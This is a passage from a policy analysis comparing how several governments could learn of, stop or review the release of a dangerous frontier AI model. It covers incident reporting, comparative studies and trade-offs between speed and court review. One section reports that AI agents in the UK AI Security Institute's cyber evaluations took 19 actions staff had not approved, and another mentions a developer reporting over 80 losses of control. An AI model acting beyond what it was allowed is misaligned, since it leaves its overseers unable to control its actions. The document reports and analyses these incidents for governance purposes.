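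Much of the plan is still undecided. The government has not defined a frontier AI company, which it could do by computing power, capability or revenue. It also has not decided what an independent evaluation involves, which incidents companies must report and how fast, how large the penalties are, or whether directors could face them personally. The plan has no start date. A parliamentary committee, whose early advice in October contained all six duties, was due to deliver its full report by 30 November.

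It is also undecided whether officials could use a company's reports against it. Australia's "limited use" protections already restrict how authorities may use certain information that a company discloses voluntarily. The committee wanted to expand them for frontier AI companies, and the rapid review recommended exploring something similar. California's case shows why companies might want this protection, since Bonta publicly cited the 80 incidents OpenAI had reported. Without it, a developer may tell officials as little as the law allows. But if the protection is too broad, a company could report a serious failure and escape punishment for it. That danger would be smaller if the protection covered only the report itself and officials could still act on evidence they gather elsewhere.

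### An incident in Britain's own laboratory

Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar failure while testing models itself. Wright reports that between 25 and 28 July, agents in the institute's cyber evaluations took 19 actions that its staff had not approved, in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. The institute's security team noticed the activity and contained it within about an hour. The institute published a report on 4 August.

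That disclosure came much faster than the one Australia got from OpenAI, and no law required it. The case also means that rules on testing incidents would need to cover government laboratories as well as companies. The British government responded with the amendment on AI incidents that it proposed in October, whose scope is still in dispute.

### Where each authority stood in December

| Authority | How it learned of the incidents | Who could compel answers | Who could order a change | Position in early December 2026 |
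|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission before their July disclosures; it received no report on the May incident | The Commission | The Commission, though its power over unreleased models is in dispute | Further questions sent in November; no announced fine or order |
| California | Public disclosure in July; OpenAI later told the Attorney General of more than 80 losses of control | The Attorney General, by subpoena | A state court | Lawsuit pending, with no ruling |
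| US federal government | Public disclosure in July at the latest | The Federal Trade Commission and prosecutors, within existing law | Mainly a federal court, if an agency brought a case | No known order or fine; kill-switch bill not law |
| Australia | OpenAI told the government months after the June intrusion | No AI regulator; other authorities within existing law | No AI regulator; courts within existing law | 18 recommendations accepted; six duties and a regulator announced but not in force |
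| United Kingdom | The AI Security Institute detected the incident in its own tests; companies disclosed theirs | No AI regulator; other regulators in their own fields | No AI regulator; other regulators in their own fields | Amendment on AI incidents proposed but not in force |

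## What comparative studies have measured

Researchers have compared national AI regimes by coding provisions, scoring whole sets of policies and tracing which words occur together in official documents. Most of these studies measure what the documents require, and few code who makes the decisions.

### Counting provisions in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues asked what rules countries without a frontier developer have made for general-purpose AI. They chose twenty jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, and left out the United States and China. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official texts for provisions in four areas:

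1. assessing risks to a whole sector or to society
2. evaluating models and verifying claims about them
3. prohibiting uses or capabilities, and detecting breaches
4. reporting serious incidents

The researchers included a document only if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or addressed risks specific to it. They coded each provision's legal force separately from its wording, because a government can write "must" in a document that creates no legal duty. When a completed search found nothing, they recorded a confirmed absence, to distinguish countries without a rule from countries nobody had checked. They recorded 382 provisions from 101 documents and 205 confirmed absences. Anthropic's Claude proposed the codes for most of these records, and a researcher checked each one against the original text.

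The main table has a row for each jurisdiction and a column for each area. Each cell gives the jurisdiction's most forceful document in that area and shows whether it is horizontal, meaning it covers AI in any field, or applies to one sector, such as finance.

All four cells in Japan's row are horizontal, but the 25 provisions behind them come from one strategy and four pieces of soft law, meaning official guidance that creates no enforceable duty. The AI Promotion Act is not among these five documents, presumably because it concerns AI in general. The incident-reporting cell rests on two provisions, one for public bodies and one for their suppliers. Neither would require a developer to report an incident merely because it had released a model in Japan.

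A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". If so, Japan's row understates the state's influence. But the government admitted in November that some AI providers had not cooperated with its inquiries, which suggests that companies do not always obey.

Only the EU has binding horizontal law in all four areas. Kenya and Japan cover all four without any hard law, Kenya partly through a bill still in committee. Across the sample, 22% of provisions are binding, and more than half of those are in the EU and Brazil. The number of provisions is a poor guide to their legal force. The United Kingdom has 44 provisions, 12 of them binding, but none of the 12 imposes a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model.

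The coding also shows when officials could act. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 forbid a use of AI and only 24 forbid a capability. Officials can test for a forbidden capability before a model is released, but they usually can't enforce a ban on a use until somebody misuses the model.

Schwab and colleagues built their categories partly from the EU's AI Act, which explains some of the EU's strong result. They chose the jurisdictions deliberately and warn against generalising from them. They write in the draft's abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but they list such a duty in South Korea's AI Basic Act among their findings. The wider pattern doesn't depend on that provision.

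### Scoring a national portfolio

Prabhakar and colleagues designed a way to score the AI policies of the EU and seven countries, including the United States and China. An evaluator first fixes the list of official documents and a cutoff date, then scores the documents on 25 criteria in five categories: safety, feasibility, scope, users' rights, and social and economic impact. Each criterion has several parts. A part gets 1 if a search finds no relevant provision and 5 if the provisions are detailed and fully specified. If the evaluator can't tell whether a provision exists, that part gets no score.

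The framework has not yet produced a ranking. In its one worked example, on legal force, the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each score 5 and Singapore's voluntary framework would score 2.

That gap would hardly affect the overall score, so a reader would learn little from the score about who can stop a release. Each category counts for a fifth of the overall score. Legal force is the fourth part of enforceability, which is one of six criteria in the feasibility category. With equal weights, its share of the overall score is at most 1/5 × 1/6 × 1/4, or 1/120, and a gap of three points changes the score by at most 0.025.

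Changing the weights can also change the order of countries. Suppose two countries each score 3 in three of the five categories. Country A scores 4 on safety and 2 on social and economic impact, and country B the reverse. With equal weights, both get 3.0 overall. If safety counts for 40% and each other category for 15%, A gets 3.25 and B gets 2.75. Giving the 40% to social and economic impact instead reverses the result. To stop evaluators from choosing weights that favour a particular country, Prabhakar and colleagues require them to declare any special weights before scoring and to report the equal-weight result as well. They leave it to later work to test how much the weights matter and whether different evaluators agree.

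The scores don't measure whether anyone enforces a policy or whether it makes people safer. Prabhakar and colleagues also acknowledge that their method favours written policy. It may underrate guidance that companies follow closely and overrate a well-drafted law that officials barely enforce. South Korea, for example, would get full marks for legal force in a year when its ministry promised no investigations or sanctions.

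### The words at the centre of policy texts

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, asked why the United States, the EU and China talk about AI safety in similar terms but regulate it so differently. They collected official texts from 2023 to 2025 and built a network of words for each jurisdiction. They generally linked two words if both appeared within the same 15-word stretch more often than chance would predict.

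They then measured each word's eigenvector centrality, which is high when a word is linked to other words with high scores. The calculation gives every word the same starting score, then repeatedly replaces each score with the sum of the linked words' scores, weighted by the strength of each link, until the relative scores settle. In a network of people, someone with a few influential friends could outrank someone with many obscure ones.

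In the EU's texts, "conformity assessment", the procedure for checking a system against the AI Act, has the highest score, 0.455. In the American texts, "finance" scores 0.401, just below "education". The scores are relative to other words in the same network, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Guo and Zhang treat the top-scoring words as signs that the EU exercises power through certification, the United States through separate sectors, and China through control of generated content.

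The words are weak evidence of who holds that power. "Finance" appears six times in the American texts, while "automated system" appears 209 times. The score for "finance" may come from lists that put it beside education, employment and health, since words that often appear together raise one another's scores. The EU term "conformity assessment" names a procedure but not who carries it out. The company does it for hiring tools and most other listed high-risk uses.

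The results also depend on which texts are included. The American collection includes a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 relied on export law that was not written for AI, so a reader of a network of AI policy texts would have had little warning of it. Guo and Zhang accept that policy texts describe an ideal that officials may not follow.

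Comparative studies offer better evidence on what each government means by "safety". The word most closely associated with it is "health" in the EU's texts, "robustness" in the American ones and "stability" in the Chinese ones. Officials from the three governments could therefore agree to cooperate on AI safety and still have different problems in mind.

### Market, state and rights

Much of this work builds on a division by the legal scholar Anu Bradford. ProMarket's *Digital Empires* (2024), an extract from Bradford's book of that name, describes three "varieties of digital capitalism". The American model is market-driven, the Chinese one state-driven and the European one rights-driven. Bradford also treats them as rivals for influence abroad. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire* argues that the more important choice is between the European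 and Chinese models, and that the United States has to decide which to side with.

The labels mainly describe what each government values, though they also suggest who decides. According to Silverchair's *PS25 Recap The Global Battle to Regulate Technology*, Bradford said in a 2025 talk that the American model hands AI governance to technology companies. That fits OpenAI's decision to hold back its model in September 2026, but not the export order that took Fable 5 off the market in June. Japan and South Korea also do not clearly fit any of the three labels.

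Sharma, Koysev and colleagues (2026), in *Global AI Regulations for FAIR and Ethics in High-Risk Use Cases*, use nearly the same labels, but their evidence shows how much depends on the product. They compared binding obligations in the EU, the United States and China for three uses of AI:

- **A robotic arm for rehabilitation, controlled by brain signals.** All three require a check before sale. An independent assessor does this in the EU, the Food and Drug Administration in the United States and the medical products regulator in China.
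- **Debt collection through a state digital currency.** China already has such a currency and may require the algorithm to be filed. The EU has only proposed one, and American law mostly acts after the fact.
- **Sharing out scarce computing power among researchers.** It is unclear whether the EU's or China's rules apply, and American institutions follow their own policies.

The supposedly market-driven country thus has prior control over the robotic arm, while the state-driven one may have none over the allocation of computing power. Sharma and colleagues also rate enforcement as "strong" in the EU and China and "moderate" in the United States, but they don't explain how they reached these ratings. Their data on Chinese enforcement come from secondary sources, and the EU's high-risk duties do not yet apply.

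Al-Maamari compared the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and China on five criteria, including adaptability and the involvement of outside groups. The study draws on laws, academic work, industry papers and interviews. Al-Maamari concludes that China's central directives allow fast action but limit outside scrutiny, while the American system encourages innovation but may fragment enforcement. The study gives no scores, so it is hard to tell how large these differences are.

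Al-Maamari cites research by the appliedAI Institute, which examined more than 100 AI systems under the EU's risk classes and found 18% high-risk, 42% low-risk and 40% unclear. Companies classify their own systems first, so they have the most discretion in the unclear cases. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 may have settled some of them.

### Attempts to code who decides

Three projects come closer to recording who holds authority, but none covers all five powers over AI risk. Schwab and colleagues coded the powers of the 144 public bodies named in the documents they studied. Of these bodies, 48% can enforce rules. Only four of the 31 created specifically for AI can do so: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates and a Kenyan commissioner's office so far only proposed in a bill. About four in five of the 144 existed before they took on AI. So in these jurisdictions,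 the power to punish a breach belongs mostly to older regulators, while many new AI institutes can only test and advise. The coding covers powers on paper, so it doesn't distinguish regulators that regularly use their powers from those that lack the staff to do so.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* uses language models to code about 1,000 documents by who proposed each one, whom it targets and who would enforce or monitor it. It finds that governments focus almost equally on companies that develop AI and those that deploy it. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes an early trial that compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the models show some biases and that most of the documents are American, so the results don't represent the world.

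The same project scores how fully each document covers 24 kinds of risk. According to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), good coverage requires several specific sentences. A long passage in a bill that never passed could therefore outscore a single statutory sentence letting an official stop a release.

Wang focuses on who should have final authority, but mainly compares developers with the organisations that use their models, judging the options by criteria such as sensitivity to context and avoiding concentrated power. The study uses examples from selected countries to support an argument about who ought to decide, and does not count who decides in practice.

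### Agreements, conflicting labels and missing evidence

The studies agree that governments use similar language about AI risk but give it very different force. Schwab and colleagues found this by counting provisions, and Guo and Zhang by tracing words. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a forum post, is consistent with this. It scores 21 laws, voluntary frameworks and company policies from 0 to 3 on 29 kinds of risk. The average score was 0.64, and hardly any of the documents had enforcement mechanisms. The scores are one person's judgment, and specialised laws lower the average because they leave out risks they were never meant to cover.

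The studies' findings are less consistent for individual countries. *The AI Pentad, the CHARME²D Model* (2025), which assessed national and EU laws as of June 2024, differs sharply from some later work.

| Jurisdiction | Conflicting classifications | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| China | *The AI Pentad, the CHARME²D Model*: separate rules for particular algorithms, becoming broader. Sharma and colleagues: comprehensive and mandatory | The first describes the scope of each law, the second the role of the state |
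| Japan | Schwab and colleagues: no hard law. Prabhakar and colleagues: a statute without penalties for companies | The first counts only rules on general-purpose AI, the second all AI policy |
| South Korea | Prabhakar and colleagues: full marks for legal force. Schwab and colleagues: no binding duty to report serious incidents | The first scores the statute's legal status, the second looks for a particular duty |
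| United Arab Emirates | *The AI Pentad, the CHARME²D Model*: "primitive". Schwab and colleagues: 32 provisions and two AI bodies with enforcement powers | The second is two years newer and includes guidance and local rules |

Most of these conflicts arise because the studies used different documents and dates, and some are smaller than they first appear. For example, only two of the Emirati provisions are binding, and both come from a financial free zone in Dubai.

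None of these studies counts how often a regulator blocked or changed a release, or estimates how much harm that prevented. Some other research comes closer to measuring what happens in practice. The 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI, which Prabhakar and colleagues describe, covers 135 countries and includes evidence of implementation. The Centre for the Governance of AI has measured how often developers delay or withhold models in Britain and the EU. But a delayed release doesn't show which official or rule caused it, or whether the model would have hurt anyone.

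Better figures would be hard to collect because China's refusals and the National Security Agency's reported interventions are not public. Estimating the harm avoided would also require a credible account of what a blocked model would have done. Schwab and colleagues propose starting with simpler fieldwork on whether authorities receive the required incident reports and act on them.

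## Trade-offs between the four places

Suppose a large developer is a week away from releasing a finished model to the public in each of the places below. According to the developer's own tests, the model can break into company networks. The developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it and keeps the weights private. No agent has escaped and nobody has been hurt, so the developer has no incident to report.

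| | Who would know the test result | Who could forbid release | How fast | Who could appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The developer, and federal officials if it volunteers the model for review | Nobody has a general power, but Commerce could require an export licence | Within hours | The developer, first to the same department |
| China | The developer; the required filing tests don't measure hacking ability | The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), by withholding a filing number | At once, because the launch has to wait for the number | The developer in principle, but an informal request for changes is hard to challenge |
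| European Union | The developer, and the Commission if it asks | The Commission, though its power before release is in dispute | Probably more than a week, unless the case is urgent | The developer, at the Court of Justice |
| Japan | The developer, and the AI Safety Institute if the developer cooperates | Nobody | Officials could only give advice | Nobody, as there would be no order |
| United Kingdom | The developer, and the AI Security Institute if it has access | Nobody | Ministers could only make a request | Nobody, as there would be no order |
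| South Korea | The developer, and the science ministry once it receives the company's safety results | Nobody, unless the developer breaks a duty under the AI Basic Act | No orders before January 2027 at the earliest | The developer, in court |

Only American and Chinese officials could reliably keep the model from the public within the week. In China the developer can't launch without a filing number, so the CAC could wait. In the United States the release goes ahead unless an official finds a law that can stop it. Commerce used export law in June and reportedly gave Anthropic as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, but the department's reading of that law was doubtful.

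The officials who understand a model's danger may not be the ones with power over its release. Britain's institute is good at measuring hacking ability, but nobody in Britain could act on its result. China's CAC could refuse the model but might never learn what it can do. Britain's knowledge also depends on Washington. According to a Politico report relayed by the Greek site Enikos, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American officials had tested them. Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, but the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

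The European Commission can demand the evidence and act on it, but a week is very little time for its procedures. It describes technical talks with developers as its "first tool of choice", with formal powers in reserve. It may also hold a structured dialogue before it asks for access to a model and another before it requests a measure, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Model providers have the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, according to the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. That regulation normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts against it. Unless the Commission treated the case as urgent, the model would be on sale before the response period ended.

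### Speed or review by a court

Officials need to act quickly because a court can't undo a cyberattack or recall stolen model weights. But officials can be wrong, and a company loses customers while it disputes their decision. Commerce and Anthropic never agreed whether the weakness in Fable 5 was unusual.

American export law strongly favours speed. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* exempts export-control decisions from the usual rules for court review of federal agencies. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756*, a company has 45 days to appeal to an under secretary in the Commerce Department. The under secretary must give written reasons but need only decide within a "reasonable time", and the restriction normally stays in force during the appeal.

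Companies therefore have some recourse, and the Cato Institute overstates the problem when it writes that they have none, but in this appeal the department reviews its own decision. A company can also ask a court to rule that officials exceeded their statutory power, as Anthropic's customer Legion LegalTech did. If the case depends on classified evidence, the government may show it to the judge without showing it to the company.

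Ordinary litigation is too slow to review a short order before it ends. The courts took nearly six months to decide one challenge to the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic and nearly seven to decide the other, while Commerce withdrew the Fable 5 order after 18 days. The Atlantic Council essay proposes that officials make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending a public model and send it to Congress within 48 hours. The suspension would lapse after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. That limit would not have shortened the Fable 5 shutdown. A prompt hearing before a judge would have helped Anthropic more, and American judges often decide requests for temporary court orders within days.

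A law could therefore let officials halt a release for a few days and require a judge's approval for anything longer. Anthropic's proposal would require a judge's approval before any halt, which guards better against a mistaken halt but might not produce a decision before launch. The AI Kill Switch Act would not help in the example. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems that a company already offers to others and incidents outside structured testing.

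### Discretion or predictable rules

With a computing threshold, developers know in advance which duties they will have, but the threshold can miss dangerous models. An official with discretion can respond to what a model does.

The drawback of discretion is that officials can use the same power for other purposes. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes American policy as "case-by-case interventions without clear rules". Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic and now sits on the White House AI task force, has vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government (The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*), and cooperation is a much vaguer standard than any measure of danger.

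A company can easily treat such a request as an order. OpenAI limited its June launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) cites an 8 July Axios report that the administration had approved a broad launch. The think tank warns that a president could approve one company's model while holding back a competitor's, and nobody outside would know why, though it has no evidence that this has happened. The James Madison Institute, another think tank, fears that a government standing between a developer and its revenue can extract concessions that have little to do with safety.

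Secrecy makes these worries hard to test. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of the voluntary reviews or disclose who took part. The administration also declined to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

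Officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish the rest of the standard. The Atlantic Council essay proposes that they state which capabilities trigger a review, how severe a danger must be, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. An attacker would learn little from a rule allowing officials to halt a model that can break into a well-defended network unaided. Publishing the standard would still leave some discretion, because someone must decide whether a particular test shows that ability.

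### Technical knowledge or independence from industry

Regulators need people who understand the models, and most of those people work for developers or depend on them for access. The danger is that regulators end up serving the industry, which is now called regulatory capture. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account, explains why this tends to happen. An industry has a large stake in each rule and organises to influence it, while the public's stake is spread over millions of people who hardly notice. South Korea's science ministry fits this account unusually well, because its job includes helping AI companies grow and it has interpreted its own law narrowly.

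A regulator may also agree with companies because they are right. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss, requires a claim of capture to show that industry pressure moved policy away from the public interest. The Korean evidence does not meet that standard, because the ministry's rivalry with other agencies also shaped the Act and the ministry had to win votes for it.

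Keeping industry at a distance can also leave a testing body dependent on politicians. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) cites former officials who said the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials will soften CAISI's findings to please the industry, while others hope the connection will bring the unit money and influence.

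Independent experts can help with part of this problem. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Commission to appoint them to evaluate a model on its behalf, so it doesn't have to rely only on a developer's results or its own small staff. But expertise can't settle how much danger is acceptable. Kaminski, the legal scholar who contrasted risk regulation with bans and liability, warns that technical decisions can hide choices about values. For example, people argue about which mathematical definition of fairness an algorithm should meet, when they really disagree about who should bear its errors.

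Kaminski also points out that risk regulation favours harms that officials can count. An agency that assesses facial recognition can measure how often it identifies the wrong person, but has no similar measure of what constant surveillance does to public life. A more accurate system would pass the assessment and might make the surveillance worse. Kaminski objects that such regulation assumes the technology only needs fixing, so nobody asks whether to use it at all.

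The EU's AI Act partly answers this criticism with its tier of banned practices, which lawmakers chose without requiring proof of measured harm. Numbers also have an advantage, because companies and courts can check whether an official applied them consistently. Kaminski's objection matters most for uses such as surveillance and hiring. It matters less in the release example, where nobody doubts that breaking into networks is harmful and the main task is measuring the ability to do it.

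### One authority or several

In *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), Wallace Oates argued that local governments should provide a service when people in different places want different things, the effects stay local and central provision saves little money. If the effects cross borders, a local government will tend to ignore the harm it causes elsewhere. By this reasoning, a state or sector regulator can sensibly decide how a landlord may use AI, but a central authority needs to make the decisions about a model that can attack networks anywhere.

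The theory assumes a central authority exists and does its job. Congress has passed no frontier AI law, so the practical alternative to California's rules has been almost no binding rules. Several authorities can also learn from one another, as the American states did.

Several authorities may also have to judge the same model, and how their decisions are combined then matters more than how many authorities there are. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed this problem in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). Suppose two reviewers each pass 20% of dangerous models and block 10% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent.

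| Rule | Dangerous models released | Harmless models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 10% |
| Both must approve | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% | 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% |
| Approval from either is enough | 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% |

Adding a second veto makes the public safer but nearly doubles the number of harmless models that reviewers block. Letting the developer choose its reviewer means fewer harmless models are blocked, but the public is less safe. These figures depend on the reviewers making different mistakes. If both rely on the developer's own test report, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second review will add delay with little extra safety. A government that wants two reviewers should therefore give them separate evidence.

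### Prior approval and the harmless systems it blocks

More than 1,200 generative AI services have passed the CAC's national filing, so prior control does not have to stop an industry from developing, though the CAC's refusals are not public. Officials still have a reason to be too cautious, because they may face an inquiry if they approve a dangerous model but are rarely blamed when a useful product never appears.

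The number of harmless models blocked depends heavily on how many models need approval. If the single reviewer from the table assessed 100 new models, two of them dangerous, the reviewer would on average catch 1.6 of the dangerous models and block 9.8 of the 98 harmless ones, or about six harmless models for each dangerous one caught. If only the ten most capable models needed approval and both dangerous ones were among them, the reviewer would catch just as many dangerous models but block only 0.8 harmless ones. The numbers are invented, but the comparison shows why a narrow approval rule is easier to defend than a general licence.

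The United States usually punishes misconduct involving AI in hiring or lending after it happens. Bowen and Lölfing, in *Patchwork vs Framework*, describe the EU's risk tiers as "gates on market access" and the American ones as triggers for enforcement after the fact. The contrast is smaller in practice, because the seller of a hiring tool in the EU assesses the tool and clears it for sale itself.

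Liability has another benefit that approval lacks. Kaminski argues that lawsuits bring out information that regulators miss, and that regulation without them can become static or captured. California's case against OpenAI may bring out such information if it gets far enough that the company must hand over its records. Lawsuits also compensate injured people, which risk regulation seldom does.

But Kaminski accepts that AI harms are often hard to trace to a cause and therefore hard to litigate. In the release example, a victim might never find the hacker or prove which model helped, and the damage could exceed what the developer can pay. That is a good reason to require approval for a few very dangerous abilities.

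Approval can also give false comfort. Kaminski cites regulators who assumed that buried nuclear waste would not escape, but the rock later turned out to have cracks through which water could carry plutonium. A test can only find a danger that someone thought to look for. Officials who approve a model therefore need reports of what it does after release and the power to reverse their approval.

### Reach over all developers or only over suppliers

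Procurement rules require no new legislation, and a government that knows what it needs the product to do can demand evidence that a regulator might have no legal right to see. But refusing to buy the model in the example would not stop its release to everyone else.

Government by contract also raises a concern about accountability. *Government by Contract* (2009), edited by the legal scholars Jody Freeman and Martha Minow, is mainly about the outsourcing of public work. It examines how citizens can oversee public functions that depend on private agreements, and whether agencies keep enough expertise to supervise them. The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" raised the same concern, because officials and one company were negotiating over the surveillance of Americans, and the public could not see or vote on the terms. Defenders of contracts can reply that both sides agree to the terms,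 and that those terms can fit a particular use better than a general law. Anthropic was able to refuse, though the Pentagon then tried to penalize it heavily for doing so.

Governing by agreement can reach companies that sell nothing to the state, but only if the agreement is enforceable. American officials who review foreign investment often negotiate conditions with companies, and by law those conditions must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by someone who led a team negotiating such agreements, applies the same test to the White House accord of September 2026. The accord's signatories only "believe" that each company "should" have the four layers of control.

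The companies have since agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee meet by then, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These dates will make it easier for outsiders to see whether a company is late, but the agreement still gives officials no penalty to impose.

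### Durable law or easy correction

A president can change AI policy quickly, but the next one can reverse it, so companies have little reason to build expensive safeguards around it. A statute is harder to remove, which also makes its mistakes harder to correct. The EU needed an amending law to postpone duties for which it had no finished standards, while Japan rewrote its national plan in about seven months.

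Legislators often fix the powers in a statute and leave the details to officials. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold unless Parliament or the Council objects, and South Korea's government can add high-impact uses by decree. This works well for numbers that will become outdated, but less well for deciding who may stop a release, because an official who can redefine the limit at will controls much of what the legislature thought it had settled.

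Even an old statute offers limited certainty if officials can reinterpret it. A recent Commerce rule requires licences for some computing power that data centres abroad provide to Chinese companies. Ryan Fedasiuk, a policy researcher who supports the rule, said that the department considered such a measure in the mid-2000s, but its legal office concluded that it lacked the authority (Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*). A company that relied on that conclusion would have wrongly expected no such rule, even though the statute had not changed.

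Just Security argues that courts would immediately block a mandatory permit system for AI models that lacked a basis in statute. That is probably right for a published rule covering every developer. Courts offer less protection against a government letter to one company, because the letter can achieve its purpose before a judge rules.

### Combining places, and authorities that disagree

When the two sides of a trade-off concern different AI systems, a country can avoid the trade-off by combining the four places. For example, a health regulator can judge diagnostic software slowly and in public while a central body has emergency powers over a few frontier models, so the country doesn't have to choose between expertise and speed. Japan's November proposal takes this approach, with binding duties only for the most capable AI and existing law for the rest.

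Sharing one decision among several bodies usually shifts the problem rather than solving it. The separate regulator that British MPs want would depend on what developers show the testing institute, and developers may show it less once its findings can lead to a ban. The Atlantic Council essay describes the same danger in the United States and recommends that the threshold for a review should not depend on what companies volunteer. That would require either compulsory access or independent evidence, so the government would need more power over developers to make the division of authority work.

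If two authorities disagree and each can block a company independently, the stricter one prevails. Anthropic won in California against one of the Pentagon's two designations, but the other still excludes it from covered defence work. An authority that needs another's help is in a weaker position. In the EU, for example, a national regulator would have to rely on the AI Office to act against a hiring tool that OpenAI built on its own model. Within the American executive branch, agencies may treat the same company in opposite ways at the same time. The Pentagon called Anthropic a supply-chain risk while Commerce had an agreement to test its models.

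Disagreement can arise even inside one department, as when the Commerce Secretary restricted Fable 5 although, by Anthropic's account, CAISI had rated its safeguards highly. The Atlantic Council essay proposes that the department be able to enforce such a restriction only after a written finding from CAISI. Under that rule, the secretary could not have acted on Amazon's discovery alone, which would have protected Anthropic from a political decision. The rule would also have given CAISI, which has $10 million a year and no permanent director, an effective veto over the government's response to a dangerous model.
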